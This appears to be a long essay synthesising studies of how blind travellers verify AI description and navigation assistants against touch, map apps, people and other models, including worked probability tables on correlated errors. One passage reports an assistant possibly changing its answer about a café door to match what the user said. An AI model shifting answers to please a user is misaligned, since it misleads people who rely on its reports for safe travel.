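In Jain and colleagues' study of SceneScout, the only one of the ten participants with some sight said, "I don't trust nothing until I touch that pedestrian signal." They explained that the signal might be missing or broken, but that they at least knew from the description what to expect. Another participant called SceneScout "a really useful tool in my toolbox" but would not rely on it for exactly what a place would be like.

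Touch is usually the best evidence available, because a traveller can't touch something that isn't there. But it may not settle her question. If the assistant says that the café door is ahead and her cane meets a door, she has confirmed only that there is a door, which could belong to the shop next to the café. A check is stronger the more likely it is to fail when the answer is wrong, and on a street full of doors, her cane would probably meet one anyway. A handle shaped like a coffee cup or the sound of a coffee grinder inside would be much better evidence.

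A failed check can be ambiguous too. One participant in *Say It My Way* said that after using her cane to look for an exit Be My AI had described, she had to work out whether she or the app had made the mistake. Users of Doubao, a general AI assistant, had the same difficulty in *Touvigation*. Participants felt more confident when guidance kept matching their surroundings as they moved. Repeated matches are better evidence than one match at the end, because a wrong direction is likely to show up after a step or two, when it is still easy to correct.

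Even a map app lets users check their progress as they travel, if they keep track of the distance to their destination. One of Pivar's participants complained that many apps don't warn people who are going the wrong way, and described being 50 metres from a place and then 100. If the distance grows when it should shrink, that is a good reason to stop, whatever the last instruction was.

None of this helps much before the journey. A person previewing a route at home can't touch the signal, and by the time she reaches it she has already relied on the description to choose the route. Even then, she can't check colours, signs or the far side of the road by touch.

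### How clear and detailed the answer is

A clear photograph is a fair reason to trust an answer. Participants in *Say It My Way* had more confidence in Be My AI when the picture was clear, and failures often occurred because the photograph missed what they were asking about or left it unreadable. Taking more pictures solved 66% of those cases. But a blind user can't see whether her picture is clear, and the app's advice on improving it was mostly general, such as holding the camera steady. She also can't judge an image's age from its clarity, since a sharp street-level image may be several years old.

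The wording of the answer is a poorer guide. Be My AI's replies were usually long and often reassuring, which kept some users going. One woman searched her refrigerator for ranch dressing through ten rounds of conversation before finding it, and explained afterwards that "I knew that the app was correct." The 24 longest conversations in the diaries ran from 8 to 21 rounds. People typically continued because the replies suggested they were making progress, but the results were mixed.

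SceneScout's participants were more suspicious of vague language. One objected to "landscaped area", which could mean grass, dirt or a park. Another asked how SceneScout could know that a district was a quiet residential area, and said, "I almost think it's making that up." The doubt was sensible, because a still photograph has no sound. Jain and colleagues found that a quarter of the sentences in the descriptions mixed what was visible with judgements such as "well-kept" or "bustling".

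Mistakes are easier to catch in a precise answer, but a precise answer isn't necessarily more likely to be right. "Figueroa Avenue" was precise but wrong, and so was the "Maintenance Yard" sign that SceneScout made up. If the description had said only "a commercial street", the participant who knew the area would have had nothing to object to. A traveller should therefore prefer specific answers because she can test them, but she shouldn't trust them more than vague ones until she has.

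### From a known street to an unknown one

Local knowledge is the best way for blind travellers to judge an answer before acting on it, but they need the most help in places they don't know. In *Exploring Levels of Control for a Navigation Assistant for Blind Travelers* (2023), nine people with no functional vision rated their confidence as travellers. The median was 5 out of 5 on familiar routes and 2 on unfamiliar ones. All five of Pivar's participants were comfortable without assistance only within about 10 to 20 minutes of home.

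SceneScout's users also said they would be more likely to preview a route in an unfamiliar place (4.5 out of 5) than in a familiar one (3.9). Yet people seem to get most of their practice with AI in familiar places. In *Say It My Way*, 88% of the diary exchanges took place in familiar surroundings and 81% indoors. A traveller who uses an assistant in a strange city may therefore trust it because it worked well at home.

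There is a case for extending that trust to unfamiliar streets. The model has no information about which streets its user knows, and its correct description of Central Avenue did not depend on the participant's memories of it. If the streets she knows were representative of those she will visit, the model's accuracy on them would be a fair estimate of its accuracy elsewhere.

A model's accuracy in familiar places may not show how accurate it is elsewhere. In the SceneScout study, the familiar places were typically neighbourhoods where participants had lived or worked, while the unfamiliar ones were all in the downtowns of major US cities. A model might do better or worse among tall buildings and crowded signs than on a residential street. Map apps also perform differently from place to place, as Google Maps did in the Boston bus stop study.

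On her own street, a blind traveller can check a description only against what she already knows, which is mostly what she has touched, heard or been told. One SceneScout participant knew a pavement well but had never known that the fence behind it was wrought iron. Another pointed out that a person could live somewhere for ten years without anyone mentioning a mural. If the description had been wrong about the fence or the mural, neither would have noticed. So even if everything she can check at home is right, she has tested only part of what the model said, and on a new street she can check almost none of it.

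A traveller's own corrections can also make the assistant seem more accurate than it is. In the earlier example, 94% of the answers she acted on at home were right because she had caught most of the wrong ones. If she remembers only the answers she acted on, she will expect 94% to be right in the next city too, but only 82% will be. She would then follow the assistant to a bus stop when she shouldn't. To avoid this, she has to count the mistakes she caught as well as the ones that misled her, which gives the assistant's actual accuracy of 80%.

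SceneScout's study had every participant explore a familiar place first and then an unfamiliar one, but it didn't test whether trust carries over from one to the other, or whether it should. Participants rated their trust only after visiting both places, and the published accuracy figures compare the two modes and the three lengths of description, not familiar places with unfamiliar ones. It is therefore still unknown whether SceneScout was less accurate on the unfamiliar streets, or whether participants trusted it less there.

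Until somebody runs that comparison, success on a known street justifies only limited trust on an unknown one. A traveller can reasonably test an assistant near home, as long as she asks the kinds of questions she will need answered elsewhere and counts every error. If it does badly, she has good reason not to rely on it in a strange city, where she would catch fewer of its mistakes. Good results justify some trust on similar streets and for similar questions, enough for decisions that need little confidence, such as finding the café door, but not for finding a bus stop or a flight of steps.

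Some people visit a place in advance so that they have less need to trust an answer about it. One of Pivar's participants, a university student with low vision, goes to a new classroom once or twice before term starts to learn the way and find a seat near the front. They do the same before some job interviews. They would still like an AI app to tell them more about a room before that first visit, and said it would "definitely put my mind at ease".

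## Why and how do people check an AI answer against other apps?

A traveller who can't visit a place in advance can consult a second source about it, and often the most convenient one is another app on her phone. Blind people were combining navigation apps long before AI could describe a street, mostly because each app left something out, but some also compared apps to find out whether one of them was wrong. Using several apps tests an answer only if the person compares what they say about the same thing, so the number of apps people use is a poor measure of how much they check.

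### Filling gaps and testing answers

Suppose the woman on her way to the café uses Google Maps for the turns and BlindSquare for the cross streets, because Google Maps doesn't announce every street she passes. If Google Maps tells her to turn right at Elm Street and BlindSquare announces Elm Street as the next junction, she has also checked the instruction. She can check one app against the other only where both give her some of the same information, so two apps with no overlap could work well together without revealing each other's mistakes.

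In *Understanding In-Situ Use of Commonly Available Navigation Technologies*, Kameswaran, Fiannaca and colleagues (2020) interviewed 23 people with visual impairments about the tools they already used. Ten of the 23 also kept a diary of their trips. The researchers' questionnaire listed Google Maps, BlindSquare, Aira and Seeing AI, among others, but no chatbots. Participants used apps to add to what they learned from a cane or dog, and to fill gaps in other apps. The researchers attributed this mainly to differences in what each tool conveys and how, such as by speech or touch.

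Swobodzinski and Parker (2019) heard much the same in focus groups for *Electronic Wayfinding for Visually Impaired Travelers*. People often used BlindSquare for junctions and Apple or Google Maps for the route on the same journey. One participant wished that developers would work together to combine all their features in a single app. That app would have the features each one lacks now, but it would leave travellers with nothing to compare it with.

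The 2020 study also contains signs of testing. The interviewers asked what errors people had encountered, how they had recovered, and whether they used several apps on one journey. The researchers' final list of themes, in Microsoft's *Appendix A (Interview Protocol and Demographics Questionnaire)*, groups complementary and contradictory apps under one heading, with separate headings for "Accuracy and Reliability" and "Route Validation". Disagreements between apps therefore probably came up in the interviews, but the list doesn't show how often, and the paper's abstract mentions only the gaps.

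People can test a map app on a route they already know. In Audioboom's recording *a walk using Google Maps and BlindSquare* (2013), someone is returning home from a restaurant several miles away. They know the route well enough without help, but they run both apps to compare the directions with what they already know, and they rate both highly at the end. Someone who has tested a map app this way a few times has some reason to check an AI model's answers against it later.

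People also use other sources to fill gaps in AI answers, which they can do without doubting the answer. A participant in *Beyond Visual Perception* described Be My AI reporting stairs in front, and wanted to know exactly where the stairs were and whether there was a railing. The participant could use a cane or a dog to find that out, even if they fully believed the app. Another participant said the app could identify obstacles "that are a little far away", beyond the reach of a cane, but might miss hazards close by.

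### The checks people use

*Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi, Lor and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of how blind people test AI answers. It is based on interviews with 26 people in the autumn of 2023. One had low vision and the rest were blind, though about half of those could perceive light. All used Seeing AI, and seven used Be My AI, which was then new. Before the interview, the researchers asked each person for one example of app output they were confident in, one they were unsure of and one they thought was probably wrong.

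Many participants tried the apps on things they already knew. One took Be My AI to a bar they visited often, and it described brands that they "knew for a fact" the bar didn't sell. They guessed that after recognising one tequila, the app had labelled the next bottle as tequila too and made up a name for it. This kind of trial tests the app more than the individual answer, since the participant already knew what the bar sold but learned something about when the app makes up details. Another participant advised beginners not to test an app on anything that would hurt them if the information was wrong.

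People also check particular answers. Participants shook cans to tell beans from corn, and one knew from the feel of the material that a shirt was the lavender one, although Seeing AI called it light blue. They also asked sighted people, casually if the question was minor and more deliberately if it was important. A check can also confirm an answer that someone doubted. A school employee doubted Be My AI's description of a vending machine in the staff room, because none of the other schools they had worked in had one. They asked a colleague who opened the door, and the machine was there.

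People also compared devices and apps. One student read letters from college with Seeing AI and again with a portable scanner. Another person got an error message in one of Seeing AI's reading modes and switched to a different mode, which found the text. One participant wanted to give their family their office phone extension for emergencies, so they first dialled the number Be My AI had read out, and the school counsellor's line rang instead.

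Comparing apps did not always help. One participant photographed a room and got conflicting descriptions from TapTapSee, an app that identifies objects, and Seeing AI. One mentioned a clock and the other a hat. Another participant could tell that Be My AI had given the wrong order for the buttons on a grill, but couldn't check with Seeing AI because it is designed to read text and the buttons had symbols.

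People didn't check everything. Those who used text recognition every day had learned that "dot corn" meant "dot com", so they didn't check it. Alharbi and colleagues regard checking and correcting AI answers as skilled work, and they question whether blind people should have to do it.

Most of these examples involve packages, documents and clothes, so we are partly guessing about how well the methods work for travel. The woman can't touch the café door until she gets there, and there may be nobody to ask on a quiet street. People can use a second app at any hour, at home or on the street, which probably explains much of its appeal for navigation, although nobody in the study said so.

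### Treating every source as provisional

*Everyday Uncertainty* (Tang, Abdolrahmani and colleagues, 2025) draws on 2024 interviews with 20 blind screen-reader users, all of whom had used generative AI. By then, these users expected it to make mistakes. One woman compared the labels on clothes with Seeing AI's descriptions because she wanted information "from at least 2 different sources" before deciding. A man who asked Gemini about government policy thought half its links were wrong or dead, but he still used it to find keywords to search for on Google.

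A traveller could do the same with a street. If an assistant mentions a bakery beside the café, she can look it up in a map app without trusting the assistant, because she has taken only a name from it.

Participants were just as wary of people. Some said that few sighted people describe things well to someone who can't see them, and one recalled being told that a room was an "oval-like square". Another said an Aira interpreter had agreed with an AI description of hands resting on a braille book, but when the picture was shared with a group, the book looked more like a sheet of candy buttons. One participant chose her sources by what they knew, asking her mother about colours and her father about cars.

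Tang and colleagues conclude that "verification" is too narrow a word for this, because people were often building an understanding from several interpretations when there was no single correct answer. That is convincing for the question of whether a sofa looks cosy, but less convincing for most questions about a route, such as which side of the road a bus stop is on. A traveller can treat every answer to that question as provisional and still expect one of them to be right.

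The study also includes a check that failed. One of the researchers, who is blind, asked Be My AI to describe a radiator's control panel, then switched its buttons on and off and reworded his questions to see whether the descriptions changed correctly. He learned that many details were wrong only when he checked with his partner. For example, the app had called the power button green when it wasn't lit. He called this a "turning point", after which he could not fully trust the results. He had been careful, but until he asked his partner, all his evidence about the panel's lights had come from the app he was testing.

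### Asking again, and asking the map

StreetReaderAI's users often went back to the same AI too. Of the 917 messages they sent to its chat, 59 (about five per person) asked it to clarify or confirm something. Froehlich and colleagues give the example "Just to confirm, there is no bike rack along the sidewalk?" The AI got the bike rack wrong more often than any other item. Asking again takes only a few seconds, but the model still works from the same pictures.

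Follow-up questions can at least expose an inconsistency. One man asked where the café door was, and the AI answered that it was directly in front of him. When he replied that he had thought the intersection was in front of him, the AI confirmed this but described the door as slightly to the left. He knew that one of the two answers was imprecise, but he couldn't tell which, and the AI may just have changed its answer to fit what he had said.

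Another participant felt that the tool was hallucinating, so she used keyboard shortcuts to confirm what road she was on and which places were nearby. The shortcuts read this information directly from Google's map data, not from the AI model. This could reassure her about her location, but it couldn't confirm anything the model had described from the photograph, such as a bench. The researchers don't report what made her suspicious or whether the AI was wrong.

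She went looking for a second source, but the man who caught the AI's mistake about the Mexican restaurant found one by accident, when he turned his virtual view and heard the restaurant's name in the map data. The prototype reads map messages in a male voice and the AI's chat in a female one to make them easier to tell apart, but he doesn't seem to have realised that they were two sources. He said that "she" had got confused about the restaurant but "did a great job describing what was around" as he turned, so he credited the AI with the map data that he had used to correct it.

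Users also tested StreetReaderAI on places they knew. Six had time to choose their own location, and most picked their home or a favourite restaurant. One woman recognised her house, predicted that a right turn would take her towards 168th Street, and made the turn. Her prediction was a better test than agreeing with a description, because she made it before hearing the answer.

In all these cases the map data was one keystroke away in the same program. Outside the laboratory, a traveller may have to leave one app to consult another, and sometimes she can't use both at once. The blind co-designer who worked with Liu and colleagues found that the live camera assistant they tried in 2025 could not run alongside a map app.

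### Checking by finger

Liu and colleagues built TouchingSpace so that people could hear an answer and check it in the same system. It runs on an ordinary Mac laptop and uses OpenStreetMap data for everything within 400 metres of a chosen spot. The trackpad serves as the map, and each point on it always represents the same point on the ground, so a user can lift her finger and return to the same place. A hum grows louder as her finger approaches a building. When her finger crosses the building's edge, the pad vibrates and the program speaks the building's name.

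A user can hold down a key to ask an AI agent about the place under their finger or how to get from there to somewhere else. With each question, the program sends the model the finger's position, an image of the map, and the direction and distance of the places on it. The agent scored 83% overall in the researchers' benchmark, but its accuracy varied widely by type of question. It was right 98% of the time about whether a place was on the map, and at least 95% of the time about direction and distance from the place under the finger, so it must have done considerably worse on other questions.

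Fourteen blind and low-vision people aged 23 to 81 tried it in sessions that averaged two hours. Eight had suggested a place they wanted to learn about, and the others chose one from a list. The researchers didn't give them specific things to find and encouraged them to think aloud.

Eight of the 14 participants checked a spoken answer from the agent by touch. When the agent told one participant that a market lay to the east, they slid a finger east on the pad until it announced the market, then asked what the market was east of. Ten participants asked the agent about something they had found by touch. One moved a finger across the gap between two buildings, judged it to be about a block, and asked for the distance in feet.

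People searching by finger can also miss a place when the AI's answer is right. The agent told one participant that four places they had missed were to the northwest. The participant moved a finger over one of the four without counting it, and said afterwards, "I don't know if the AI was hiding it or not". Because the agent was so accurate about directions, a failed search was quite likely to be the person's own mistake.

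Five participants heard an answer that conflicted with what they had felt on the pad or what they remembered of a place they had visited. Four kept their own view, and the fifth doubted their own memory. One of the four had eaten at a restaurant and rejected what the agent said about its food: "Bechamel is not vegan." Another rejected the agent's claim that a shop was online only, because they had been there. A third had felt the distances between three shops on the pad and thought the agent had those distances the wrong way round. The fourth rejected a direction, saying "I've gone there many times", but the direction was correct and they had misunderstood it.

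Trusting one's own experience was therefore right about the shop but wrong about the direction. Five cases are too few to show how often it is right. The co-designer was more cautious. They would test a machine on things they knew, such as the height of a fence or the number of steps, and if its answer differed from their memory, they accepted that either could be right.

The map sometimes changed people's minds. One participant had always travelled to a pharmacy from home and believed it was in a different town from the accessibility centre they visited. The pad showed them five minutes' walk apart. Unlike the person who had been to the shop, this participant had no direct experience to check the map against, because they had never walked between the two places. Ten participants compared the map with a place they knew. One predicted a roller rink across the street, and about a minute later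 the pad named it. Another found the map close to their memory, then asked a question that testing it on a familiar place doesn't answer: "can I count on this for a place I don't know?"

These counts probably overstate how much people check in daily life. The participants had two hours, a researcher beside them, and a map they could consult with one movement of a finger. Even so, one said afterwards, "I didn't even consider if I trusted it or not", and three trusted the agent as a whole and said they had seen no mistakes. The participant who had caught the error about the shop also kept trusting the agent, explaining that "Google Maps glitches sometimes".

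Thirteen of the 14 participants asked for details they couldn't check by touch on a trackpad, such as opening hours, menus, prices or toilets. For such answers, one participant mentioned a number to call, one wanted to look the answer up elsewhere, and one relied on what they already knew.

### Why use a map app as the reference?

None of these researchers recorded anyone checking an AI's answer about a real journey in a separate map app. StreetReaderAI and TouchingSpace come closest, but both had the map built in. Many blind people would ask a person first. When Froehlich and colleagues asked participants how they would otherwise get the information StreetReaderAI gave them, most said they would rely on other people, while three mentioned tools such as Google Maps or VoiceVista and walking around the area. Of the 14 people who tried TouchingSpace, at least seven named guides, acquaintances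 or staff among their usual sources of information, and four named Google Maps, Apple Maps or BlindSquare.

But some of the people Tang and colleagues interviewed hesitated to call a volunteer because the quality of help varied, or because they would have to start again with a stranger after spending time with the AI. One said that Be My AI had "drastically cut down" his calls to volunteers. Participants gave these reasons for turning to software before people, but their reasons for choosing a map app in particular are less well documented.

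Familiarity is the best-supported explanation. Most of StreetReaderAI's testers already used Google or Apple Maps, and one person who tried TouchingSpace preferred to keep using the route app they trusted. The 2013 recording shows someone deliberately building that trust. A person who has followed the same map app for years has far more experience of its mistakes than she could get from a few weeks with an AI assistant. She may know that it tends to announce turns late. No participant gave this familiarity as the reason for choosing a map app as a check, so the explanation is still an inference.

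A map app also gives the same answer each time, because it looks its answers up. Blind users value this consistency. Alharbi and colleagues found that people compared apps to see whether the results were consistent, and the co-designer of TouchingSpace complained that the camera assistant reversed directions. But nobody said they trusted maps for this reason. That explanation is an inference from how map apps and AI assistants work.

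Names make an AI's answer easier to compare with a map app. A user can look for "Elm Street" or a restaurant's name in the app's list, but the app has nothing to match with "a lively corner with outdoor tables". Both of StreetReaderAI's users were able to use the map data this way. Some people also use names to keep track of where they are. One participant in the TouchingSpace study said of landmarks, "They just help me know where I'm at, that I'm not lost." She was explaining why she wanted to know her surroundings, so applying her comment to checking an AI's answer is again an inference.

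Map apps can check only some of an AI's answers, because they seldom list features such as pavements, obstacles and doors. Only about 9% of the messages to StreetReaderAI's chat asked about nearby places, which a map app can answer directly. Far more asked whether something was there, often one of those features. The share that a map app could check may be higher in everyday use, because Froehlich and colleagues deliberately included some tasks that only street view images could answer.

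A map app may not confirm the exact position of even a named place. *Field evaluation of a mobile app for assisting blind and visually impaired* (2023), the Boston bus stop study, reports that Google Maps often failed to get people close enough to a stop, even though they started only 30 to 50 metres away. If an assistant tells the woman that her bus leaves from outside the library, Google Maps can confirm there is a stop there but may not lead her to the pole.

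She would do better to phone the café and ask whether it has a step at the door. Two of the people who tried TouchingSpace already contacted places before setting out, and a third arranged for someone to meet them.

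## When does a second source settle the matter?

A second source should be accurate and unlikely to share the AI's mistakes. If the question is whether a café has a step at its entrance, whoever answers the café's phone can look at the door. They are likely to be right, and they have no reason to repeat an AI's mistake. An accurate source adds little if it tends to be wrong on the same questions as the AI.

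### Two answers to one question

As an illustration, take a yes-or-no question, such as whether a bus stops on the near side of the road. Let the AI be right 86% of the time, which was StreetReaderAI's score, and a second source 90% of the time, which is an invented figure. Assume also that their errors are independent, so the second source is right 90% of the time whether or not the AI is. Out of 1,000 such questions, the results would be:

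| | Second source right | Second source wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 774 | 86 |
| AI wrong | 126 | 14 |

When both sources are wrong about a yes-or-no question, they give the same answer. They therefore agree 788 times, and 774 of those answers (98%) are right. They disagree 212 times, and the AI is right in only 86 of those cases (41%).

The traveller can be very reassured here when the two sources agree, but a disagreement settles almost nothing. Before checking, she had an answer with an 86% chance of being right. When the sources disagree, the better of her two answers has a 59% chance. She has still learned that this is a question to ask somebody else. If she took only the 212 disagreements to a third independent source that was also right 90% of the time, and went with the majority, she would answer about 965 of the 1,000 questions correctly.

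Agreement between two sources is stronger evidence when the question has many possible answers. If a blind traveler asks which street a stop is on, two sources that are both wrong will often name different streets. A match on "Elm Street" is therefore better evidence than two "yes" answers to "Is the stop on Elm Street?"

All of this assumes that the two sources' errors are independent. Suppose the second source repeats the AI's answer half the time, perhaps because both got it from the same place. The two now agree 894 times and are right in 817 of those cases, so an answer they agree on is right only 91% of the time, and they share 77 errors instead of 14. If the second source always repeats the AI, an answer they agree on is right 86% of the time, the same as before she checked. Two apps may rarely contradict each other because they share a source, so rare disagreement alone doesn't show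 that they are trustworthy.

Most real pairs of sources probably fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often both will be wrong:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is zero if they are independent and rises as the sources get more of the same questions wrong. With error rates of 10% and 5%, both sources are wrong 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent, and up to 5% of the time if they are not. Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.25 between the answers of pairs of language models. For the traveller's two sources, a correlation of 0.25 would raise the share of questions that both get wrong from 1.4% to 4%, and lower the chance that an answer they agree on is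 right from 98% to 95%.

### Where sources share their errors

Some map apps that look like separate sources use the same records. BlindSquare takes its streets from OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers edit, and its shops and other places from Foursquare, a commercial database, according to BlindSquare's FAQ. Foursquare's *Pioneering accessible navigation with BlindSquare* dates the Foursquare arrangement to 2012. Apple also credits OpenStreetMap, among other providers, in the legal notice for Apple Maps. The OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Apple* page says Apple uses the data in some regions where commercial providers have less coverage.

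The overlap may extend to shops. Search Engine Land's *Foursquare Joins Apple Maps Data Sources As Company Builds Out Ecosystem* reported in 2015 that Apple had added Foursquare to its suppliers of business listings. Nobody outside Apple knew how much weight it gave those listings, and the arrangement may have changed since. BlindSquare's search also queries Apple Maps directly, according to its undated user guide. A traveller who finds a café through that search and then confirms it in Apple Maps may have checked the same record twice.

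An older AFB guide, *Three Blindness-Aware Mobile Navigation Apps*, describes an app called Seeing Eye GPS that could take its places from Foursquare, as BlindSquare did. Google Maps is probably a better check on BlindSquare, because Google says it has its own database of more than 250 million places.

Even two apps with separate maps usually get the walker's position from the same phone. If the phone's GPS places her on the wrong side of the road, both apps will describe the wrong side, so she can't use their agreement to confirm where she is standing.

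An AI assistant may also get its answer from the map she plans to check it against. Developers who use Google's Gemini models can let the model query Google Maps when a question concerns a place, according to Google's developer documentation. A lighter version, which Google calls a "truth anchor", gives the same kind of facts to agents built on other companies' models. So an assistant without Google's name on it may still be using Google's record of where the café is. If that record is wrong, the assistant and Google Maps will give her the same wrong location.

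The comparison still shows whether the model passed the record on correctly. Opening the map would catch mistakes like NaviNote's failures to fetch its own records or StreetReaderAI's error about the Mexican restaurant, but it would not reveal that a café had moved.

Different apps may also run on the same AI model. Be My Eyes developed its AI assistant, Be My AI, with GPT-4 (OpenAI, *Be My Eyes*), and by 2025 the assistant was running on GPT-4o (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025, *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*). Anyone who checked Be My AI against ChatGPT then may have been asking the same model twice. Either app may use a different model now.

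### Asking the same model, or a different one

Asking the same model again is the easiest check, and probably the weakest. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed tests in which models answered each question 50 times. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the graduate-level science questions, which had four options each. Its most common answer was right on 48% of all these questions, and on only 52% of those it answered consistently.

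Current models get far more of these questions right, and questions about a bench differ from questions about quantum chemistry, so the 48% figure can't be applied to today's navigation assistants. But these assistants can probably also repeat a mistake as consistently as a fact. A changed answer is more informative than a repeated one. StreetReaderAI was right about the bike rack in some sessions and wrong in others, so a user who asked again in a new session had some chance of hearing a contradiction. If the user asked again in the same session, the model still had its earlier answer in the conversation.

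Asking the opposite question is slightly better than asking the same one twice. If an assistant says yes when asked whether the café is left of the junction and, in a new chat, yes when asked whether it is right of it, the user knows without another source that one of those answers must be wrong. Gorbett and colleagues used this idea to find errors that two models shared. Depending on the set of questions, both models also contradicted themselves in this way on 30% to 78% of the false statements they had both accepted. But the method misses the error when a model has the two sides reversed, because the model will consistently say no to the correct side and yes to the wrong one.

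A model from a different company is a better check than another from the same company, but by less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on a set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company matched more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. More accurate models are less likely to both be wrong, but when they are, they are more likely to mislead a user by agreeing.

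Gorbett and colleagues asked 15 models that anyone can download to judge whether statements were true. When two models both accepted a statement about a simple fact, such as which of two numbers is larger, it was false less than 3% of the time. On three harder sets, which involved short passages and film reviews, the rate was 8% to 37%. The researchers also read the models' judgements from internal activity instead of from answers. With one such method, pairing models from different families cut the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Disagreement exposed only about two fifths of the better model's errors.

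Both studies used text, not photographs of streets. With photographs, two models can also miss the same object because it isn't visible in the picture, such as a bench hidden behind a parked van. Taking a second picture from a few steps away may therefore help more than sending the first one to a second model.

The study by Chen, Iyer and Pavel did use pictures, and its results are more encouraging. Fifteen blind people, some with light perception, looked for unreliable claims in descriptions of nine deliberately difficult images, including a medication and a graph on a screen. For each image, they got either one description, a list of nine (three each from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), or a summary of where the models agreed and differed across those nine. They flagged an average of 0.53 claims per image with one description and 2.62 with the summary, 4.9 times as many.

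False alarms also rose, from 5 with single descriptions to 13 with the summary and 17 with the list. But as a share of the claims that could be checked against the picture, they fell from 22% (5 of 23) to 13% (13 of 104) with the summary and barely changed with the list, so people weren't just becoming suspicious of everything. Participants found more mistakes partly because nine descriptions contain more of them than one does. With the summary, they gave inconsistency as their reason for 94% of the claims they flagged, so they would mostly have missed a mistake that all three models made.

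### What each source can test

A map app that never lists benches will show no bench whether or not there is one, so people can't use it to check what the AI said about benches.

The table below sorts some common claims by what can test them. The entries are judgements based on the evidence so far, and they will vary by app and city.

| What the AI said | Can a map app test it? | What else could settle it |
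|---|---|---|
| The next street is Elm Street | Usually | A passer-by, or an interpreter reading the sign |
| The bakery comes before the café | Usually, if it lists both | A passer-by, or staff at either shop |
| The bus stop is outside the library | Roughly, but it may miss the pole by metres | A passer-by, or touching the pole |
| There is no step at the door | Seldom | A phone call, or the cane on arrival |
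| There is a bench on the way | Seldom in ordinary apps | An interpreter, a passer-by or the cane |
| The pavement is clear today | Seldom | A passer-by, an interpreter or the cane |
| The crossing has an audible signal | Seldom | Listening for it, or finding the button |

Benches deserve more attention than the table gives them, because somebody may have mapped them. In *REST*, Fulman and Mazumdar (2026) planned walking routes with enough places to sit for older people in Mannheim, Germany, and compared OpenStreetMap with street photographs of the city centre. OpenStreetMap had a seat within 20 metres of 45 of the 50 benches they checked from the photographs. The photographs showed 47 of the 50 mapped seats they checked, and the other three may be newer than some of the photographs.

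Records that good would help with the AI's weakest answers. By the earlier rough estimate, about 15% of StreetReaderAI's "no" answers were wrong. If a map misses one bench in ten, lists none that don't exist, and has misses unrelated to the AI's, then checking that the map also shows no bench would reduce the chance of a wrong "no" from 15% to about 2%. The last assumption is doubtful. Fulman and Mazumdar started from benches that software had already detected in photographs, so their sample left out the benches that are hardest to see, which an AI is also most likely to miss.

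Even when a map or database records a feature, the traveller's own app may not include it. BlindSquare downloads only the streets from OpenStreetMap, not the benches. According to its FAQ, it also can't use the specialised databases of tactile paving and audible signals, because Foursquare's terms don't allow it to combine them with Foursquare's place data.

Central Mannheim is also not typical. *Sidewalk Stewards* (2026) says that OpenStreetMap's pedestrian data varies widely between cities, neighbourhoods and income levels, and that few governments keep a reliable inventory of their pavements. In a poorly mapped district, a pavement may be missing from the map only because no volunteer has drawn it.

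People can answer most questions that maps can't, but a person is an independent source only if they look for themselves. In Austin, Corona's interpreter became an independent source only after switching from the faulty map to the camera. After confirming a landmark on camera, and so their location, the interpreter used a different map to write out directions from there. It therefore helps to ask an interpreter, or a stranger holding a phone, whether they can see the place or are reading from a map.

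### When a check is worth making

A check pays for itself when the loss it is expected to prevent is greater than what it costs, counting the time, the attention and the good answers it leads her to reject. The earlier example gives all the pieces. Let B and L again be the gain from a right answer and the loss from a wrong one, and let C be the cost of checking. If she would otherwise have followed the AI, and she drops its answer whenever the second source disagrees, the check is worth making when

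0.126L − 0.086B > C.

The first number is how often the second source catches a mistake, and the other is how often it raises a false alarm. At the café door, where B and L are both five minutes, the left side comes to 0.2 minutes, so she should check only if checking takes less than 12 seconds. Asking somebody standing there may be that quick, but opening another app probably isn't.

At the bus stop, where a mistake means losing 45 minutes, the same check saves her more than five minutes on average. It is worth a little over three minutes to a traveller who keeps to the 90% threshold there, because she would not follow an 86% answer alone but can use it when the sources agree. Participants in the study by Chen, Iyer and Pavel had up to four minutes for each image, which would be far too long to spend checking the door and about the most anyone should spend checking the bus.

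If the second source repeats the AI half the time, it catches half as many mistakes and raises half as many false alarms, so the five minutes drop to two and a half. If it always repeats the AI, the check is useless, however quick it is.

Checking also becomes less useful as models improve, and can even do harm. Suppose the AI is right 97% of the time, about what the best current models scored on easy visual questions, while the second source stays at 90%. In 1,000 questions, the second source would catch 27 mistakes and raise 97 false alarms. When the two disagree, the AI is right 78% of the time. At the café door, a traveller who dropped the AI's answer at every disagreement would do worse than one who never checked, but at the bus stop the check still saves her about 44 seconds, because missing the bus is much worse than ignoring good advice.

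A check is also useless if no result would change what she does. If two sources that agree are right 98% of the time, that is still far below the 99.998% she would need before stepping into a road, so checking a second app doesn't help her there. These calculations also count the minutes a check takes but not the attention, which is much harder to spare on the pavement than at a kitchen table.

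## What changes when the check has to be made while walking?

On the evening before her trip, the woman going to the café can sit down with a laptop and a phone. If an assistant tells her the café is just past a bakery, she can look both up in a map app, ask again in a new chat, or ring the café. The next day she has the same apps on the pavement, but her cane takes up one hand, she needs her hearing for the traffic, and every step brings her closer to the place she is asking about. She gains some checks by being there, such as touching a door or asking a passer-by, but loses others, mostly those that compare one app with another.

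### Hands and hearing

The phone takes up her other hand. She has to hold it upright and aim it to use the camera, and swipe and tap to use a map through a screen reader. She can hardly do both without standing still, and she can't explore a map with her finger as TouchingSpace's users did on a trackpad.

In *InSight*, Zheng, Wei and colleagues (2026) accompanied a blind man in his fifties on a 500-metre walk to a place he had never visited. He used BlindSquare, which could not locate him precisely enough to tell him when to turn. He stopped often, kept asking whether he had reached the next crossing, and after one turn no longer knew which way he was facing. He already used Be My AI in daily life, and it might have described a sign or a shopfront, but he told the researchers that it was little help while walking because he had to stop and hold up the phone. He usually prepared for unfamiliar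 routes, for example by first walking them with a sighted friend.

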